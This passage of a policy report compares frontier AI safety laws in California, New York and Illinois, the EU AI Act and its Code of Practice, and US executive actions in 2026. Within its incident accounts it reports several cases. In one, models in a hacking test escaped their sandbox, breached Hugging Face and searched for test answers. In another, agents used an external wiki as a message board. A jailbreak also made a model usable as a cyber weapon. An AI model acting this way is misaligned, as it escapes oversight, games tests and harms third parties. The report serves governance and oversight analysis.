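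| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
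| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Complying with all three laws should take little more work than complying with one. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on such laws, expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin. All three laws allow a state agency to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. This covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but can cover the whole act in Illinois, though only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

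### The first complaint under SB 53

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies complied with SB 53 in its first year. Companies publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state, so the law produces no official list. Incident reports go to Cal OES in confidence, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). State officials may pass the reports to legislators and the governor, and from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Until then, outsiders have no official way to know how many reports it has received.

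The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop any model with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

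OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model report.

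Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project also questioned whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already scored highest in international tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but SB 53 makes that a difficult defense. The law excuses a reasonable, good-faith mistake in a public statement, but has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised. If courts interpreted unclear wording in companies' favor, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have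 sought a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected this environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions and, according to the local news site Mission Local, about 700 AI agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

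OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

Snow's conclusion follows fairly directly from the definition. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, but no deaths or injuries were known, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion. Only the part about deception could arguably have applied. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking. To establish a breach, the Attorney General would still have to show that the models had used deception and that this had materially increased catastrophic risk.

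The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. This incident went unreported because the definition requires death, injury or enormous damage, which excludes most near misses. Under the state AI laws, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it has hurt someone or involves certain kinds of deception. Regulators in other fields, such as aviation, collect reports of near misses so that they can act before an accident.

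Other laws gave officials more grounds to act. On 3 August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states without frontier AI laws wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The next day, Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. Even if SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, Bonta could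 ask whether the company had followed its own framework, which must cover the risks of internal use.

### Is the transparency approach working?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the incident that he still considered the law strong, though unfinished. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little. He says a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and follow it.

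The two most substantial assessments, both from think tanks, support the general approach. In October 2026 John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is weaker for incident reporting than for safety frameworks, because the statute defines an incident and California would need to pass a new law to change the definition.

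The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, published in November, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It argues that much depends on how officials answer questions the statute leaves open, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. It also lists what California still lacks, including stronger arrangements for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports the point about incident information.

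The Carnegie report's support is not entirely independent. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the California study that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works at Cal OES. Their experience makes the report useful on practical questions, but people with less of a stake might judge the approach more harshly.

In August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations within about two months. The recommendations were to cover wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, and "kill switches" for shutting models down (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).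 The vetoed SB 1047 had also included outside audits and a shutdown capability. On 18 November the governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

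## What does the European Union require, and how has it enforced its rules?

The European Union has given its AI regulator much stronger powers than the US states gave theirs. The EU AI Act states the duties of frontier developers in a few broad paragraphs, and a voluntary code of practice gives detailed steps for meeting them. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them or order a model off the market until a year later. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and warned that it could recall models. It does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

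### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, requires each developer to prepare:

- technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, which regulators can ask to see;
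- information for companies that build products on the model, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
- a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect owners' refusals to let others mine their work for data;
- a public summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois impose no comparable duties on copyright or training data.

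### Four more duties for the most capable models

Developers of a *model with systemic risk* have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and could spread widely and do serious harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. A model normally qualifies when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, though the Commission can also designate models below 10^25. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model.

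The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the Act's text, lists four additional duties:

1. *Evaluation:* test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
2. *Risk assessment and mitigation:* find and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
3. *Incident reporting:* keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures.
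4. *Cybersecurity:* protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act does not set the number of days a company has to report an incident or define how much risk is too much. It left such details to codes of practice and, later, to formal technical standards.

### How the Code turns duties into steps

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after independent experts led the drafting for nine months. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter is largely a standard form for technical documentation. The safety and security chapter is much more demanding and is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

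Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety chapter as a cycle that a developer must complete before it releases a model:

1. Write a safety framework, with criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must look for others and write scenarios for each risk.
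3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and gathering outside evidence such as records of past incidents.
4. Compare the results with the acceptance criteria.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and go back to step 2.
6. Send the AI Office a model report before release.

Between full cycles, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as set amounts of training compute.

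The acceptance criteria matter most. A developer divides each risk into tiers, usually by capability, and states which safeguards each tier requires. For example, one tier might begin when a model can help a novice with single steps in making a pathogen, and the next when it can guide the novice through the whole process. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It sets the tiers itself, as in California, but in the EU it must justify its choices to a regulator that can demand changes.

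In the framework, the developer must also forecast when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. SB 53 has no such requirement. The forecasts could give the AI Office months of warning about a dangerous capability, though developers have been surprised before by what their own models could do.

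Developers must reassess their frameworks at least once a year. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reviews, so the Code's triggers for an earlier review matter. One trigger is a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks have become unacceptable. The Code does not require a separate report on each near miss, but developers must consider near misses when identifying risks.

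For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was or may have been involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
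| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the two-day reporting period. Companies have longer to report a death than a cyber breach, probably because establishing whether a model contributed to a death takes longer, and because a breach can spread while the company investigates. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

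Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company from the previous section, would be well above the EU threshold. Suppose it signs the Code, plans to sell its model in Europe, and notifies the Commission on 2 February, the day it starts training. It must finalize its framework by 2 March and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Its model report is due before the release on 1 June. If thieves copied the model's weights in July and nobody was hurt, Larkfield would have five days to tell the AI Office, but it would not have to report the theft in California.

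The public may learn less under the Code than under SB 53. California requires Larkfield to publish its framework and model report but not to file them. Under the Code, the regulator receives the full documents, while the public gets only summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that operate in both places therefore publish their documents under SB 53 and give the full versions to the EU regulator under the Code.

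### Who signed, and what signing changes

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed. In guidance on the start of enforcement, the European Commission said that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code and were putting it into practice.

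Meta, which did not sign the Code, has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as Google, which did. To show that it complies, a signatory can point to the steps in the Code, while a company that has not signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. That could mean justifying its own testing methods from first principles.

Signing doesn't guarantee that the Commission will be satisfied, either, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore goes too far when it describes regulators as assuming that companies following the Code meet the law. The Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that meet a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Signatories do have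 one further advantage, because the Commission must take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Does the Code go further than the Act?

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, explained the refusal in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act. In *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the law firm Latham & Watkins also called the obligations extensive, and warned that the Code's instructions for compliance and audit structures might conflict with how companies already organised this work.

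The Code goes beyond the Act most clearly on external evaluation. The Act does not require it, as CSIS points out, but the Code calls for it in many cases. Article 55 of the Act also does not mention forecasts of when a developer will reach the next risk tier.

The drafters replied that the Code is voluntary. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs and vice-chairs say their chapter specifies one way to comply with part of the Act. The chapter links its commitments to articles of the Act and calls for less scrutiny where the risk is lower. It also encourages the AI Office to recognise other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

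The drafters are right that the Code is legally voluntary, but companies are still under pressure to sign it. A company that refuses must persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate, and the Office will naturally compare that approach with the Code. However, a developer would struggle to meet the Act's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation without doing most of what the Code describes. Meta's objection is strongest on external evaluation, because legislators could have required it in the Act but did not.

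The Code also leaves companies some freedom. Latham & Watkins found that it left several questions unanswered, such as how to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission. The package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

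Frontier developers got no such delay for their models. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) confirmed in August that regulators could enforce Articles 53 to 55. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the postponement would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. A company that sells both a frontier model and recruitment software built on it therefore got the 16-month delay only for the software.

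The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The AI Office is the only body that can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Office's main powers by article:

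| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two limits on fines are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with €50 million, the €15 million limit would be 30 percent of turnover, so the maximum fine is proportionally much harsher for small companies. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model is safe.

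A separate regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the servers that run the model, including access beyond what the developer's own staff have. It can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

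The same regulation lets the Commission act before a model is released. In urgent cases, such as an imminent threat of serious harm to health, the Commission can order interim measures to keep a model off the market if there is prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. None of the three US state laws gives a regulator this power. The EU still has no licensing system, so developers can release a model without approval unless the Commission intervenes.

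Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Before ordering a restriction or recall, the Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The effect of a recall would depend on how the developer had released the model. OpenAI or Anthropic could comply by cutting off customers in the EU, since their leading models run on servers they control. A developer that had published its model's weights could not recall the copies users had already downloaded.

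The European Commission has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when these are not enough. It had held such dialogues throughout the previous year. They can fix problems quickly, but outsiders cannot see what the Commission asked for or what the companies conceded.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports that date. It reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said the Commission used its powers for the first time that week. Some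 sources give the date as 29 August, probably because Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

On 1 September the Commission said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

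Most of the letters were about copyright. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Many developers had published summaries that lacked detail, or none.

A smaller group, including some developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

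- how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitored the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The list of recipients is therefore a poor guide to which companies worried the Commission most. The letters, titled "Simple request for information", were a mild first step, since a company that ignored one would normally get a second request before it risked a fine.

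On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, whose agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about this for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it had received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. California's reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check their timing either.

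On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry into hacking by both companies' agents during tests. Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said the same day that global competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models.

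Some legislators wanted more than questions and warnings. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a fast-changing field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his criticism and a New York Times finding that worries about competitiveness and shortages of staff and money had slowed the Act.

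The staffing figures partly support the critics. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before the powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose appointment was announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could provide evidence that a small staff would struggle to find alone. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

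## How does the US executive branch control the release of new models?

No US federal statute requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. In June 2026 the executive branch nevertheless caused Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use and OpenAI to delay the general release of another. It applied export-control law to Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. Both interventions came within four weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Since August, the administration has reportedly had a framework for examining models before release, but it has kept the document secret.

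### From deregulation to Mythos

President Trump began his second term by removing federal AI rules, starting with President Biden's executive order. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control that covered model weights. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning a technological race. But it also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, to test frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers.

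CAISI works by agreement with companies. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These agreements let officials examine a model but give them no legal power to delay or block its release. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for publishing the results.

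Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 changed the administration's position. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the June executive order to Anthropic's announcement of the model's hacking abilities.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of computer systems. Section 3 deals with new models, and gave agencies 60 days to set up:

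- a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities;
- a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, would designate a model a "covered frontier model";
- a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

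The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so officials could see it well before the public does. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

The designation depends only on a model's cyber capability, not on how much compute went into training it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company, used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The NSA director could designate it, although it would fall below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. A much larger model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but had only ordinary hacking skills, would be outside the order.

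Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Center for American Progress calls the later action against Anthropic "a stark contradiction" of the order. The action was certainly a political reversal, but the clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement ten days later without breaching the order's wording. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

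The Congressional Research Service also found practical gaps in the order. It left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find a model's risks. Storing sensitive details about the models on federal computer systems would also give hackers a new target.

### The export-control directive on Anthropic

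On 12 June, shortly after releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it offered to the public (Brennan Center, 2026), Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. These letters notify a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules usually require. The Commerce Department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

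Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. An American customer, for example, may employ foreign nationals. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide.

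The dispute had begun with a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable 5 that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

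Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to decide between them. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific national-security rationale. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. He said the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

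Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, and the two sides were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, so hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the controls.

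Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, so vetted organisations regained access to the restricted model while the public model was still unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored both models from 1 July.

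### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

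Both provisions apply to exports, and using a model over the internet probably isn't one. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model.

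The department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support that view, because they treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under those controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the responses. The laboratory can thus acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not bring the running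 version under the rule, it is hard to see why it should do so for a model.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Working attack software might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered both models entirely, so it also blocked uses such as a French student getting help with an essay.

The directive is also vulnerable because of its breadth. The military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, but the directive applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on these grounds.

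Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls the company was challenging, which left the legal questions unresolved. The government might have done better in court than its critics expected. Judges tend to defer to it on national security, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that commentators had wrongly predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic.

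The department therefore has a fairly strong legal basis for controlling model weights but a weak one for controlling all foreign use. That distinction did little to protect Anthropic in practice, because it had 90 minutes to comply and a lawsuit takes weeks at best.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. It had planned to open the model to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". The company described the restriction as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

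Officials made a request rather than issuing an order, so OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge and the public had no stated reasons to examine. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that AI companies complied because they expected resisting to harm them more. This is plausible, since OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight. OpenAI also supplied the Defense Department, which gave it another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

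The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, close to the deadline in the executive order, and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain that run their own tests. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

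The secrecy is awkward beside SB 53, which makes large developers publish their tests and thresholds while the federal government keeps its own secret.

### The Accord and the SI Force

In the autumn the White House turned to public promises. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered agencies to use for AI that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should have:

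1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and use, and prevent unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

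On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Accounts differ on whether he shares the leadership with one colleague or three, but all those that name a deputy or partner include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

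The SI Force's mandate is to coordinate the government's work on AI, consult companies, consumers, religious groups and infrastructure operators, and review current law. Within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The SI Force has a weak legal basis. Trump announced it on social media without saying what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Congress did not create it, and a presidential announcement cannot by itself give a task force authority over private companies. Some members run agencies that do have legal powers. For instance, the FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and might try to use that power against a company that publicly signed the Accord and then ignored it. The SI Force has demanded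 that developers hire external auditors by 31 December, but there is no known penalty for missing the date, so the demand is best understood as pressure to keep a promise in the Accord.

Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected oversight of AI to develop through discussion, much as financial firms developed risk models in cooperation with regulators. His comparison leaves out that financial regulators can inspect and penalise firms under statutes, and that firms negotiate with that in mind. The nearest equivalent in AI so far is AI companies' memory of what happened to Anthropic in June.

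### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics on both left and right say the federal arrangement for releasing frontier models is mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-friendly think tank, argues that the June order set up an involuntary preapproval regime for these models. The table compares the arrangement as of December 2026 with a typical licensing system, such as the one for new medicines.

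| Feature of a licensing system | Present in the US? |
|---|---|
| A law that forbids release without permission | No. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two models |
| A public definition of what needs permission | No. The NSA director applies a classified threshold |
| Public standards for approval | No |
| An application process with a deadline for decisions | Partly. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, but no public deadline binds the government |
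| Official examination before release | Yes, if the developer agrees |
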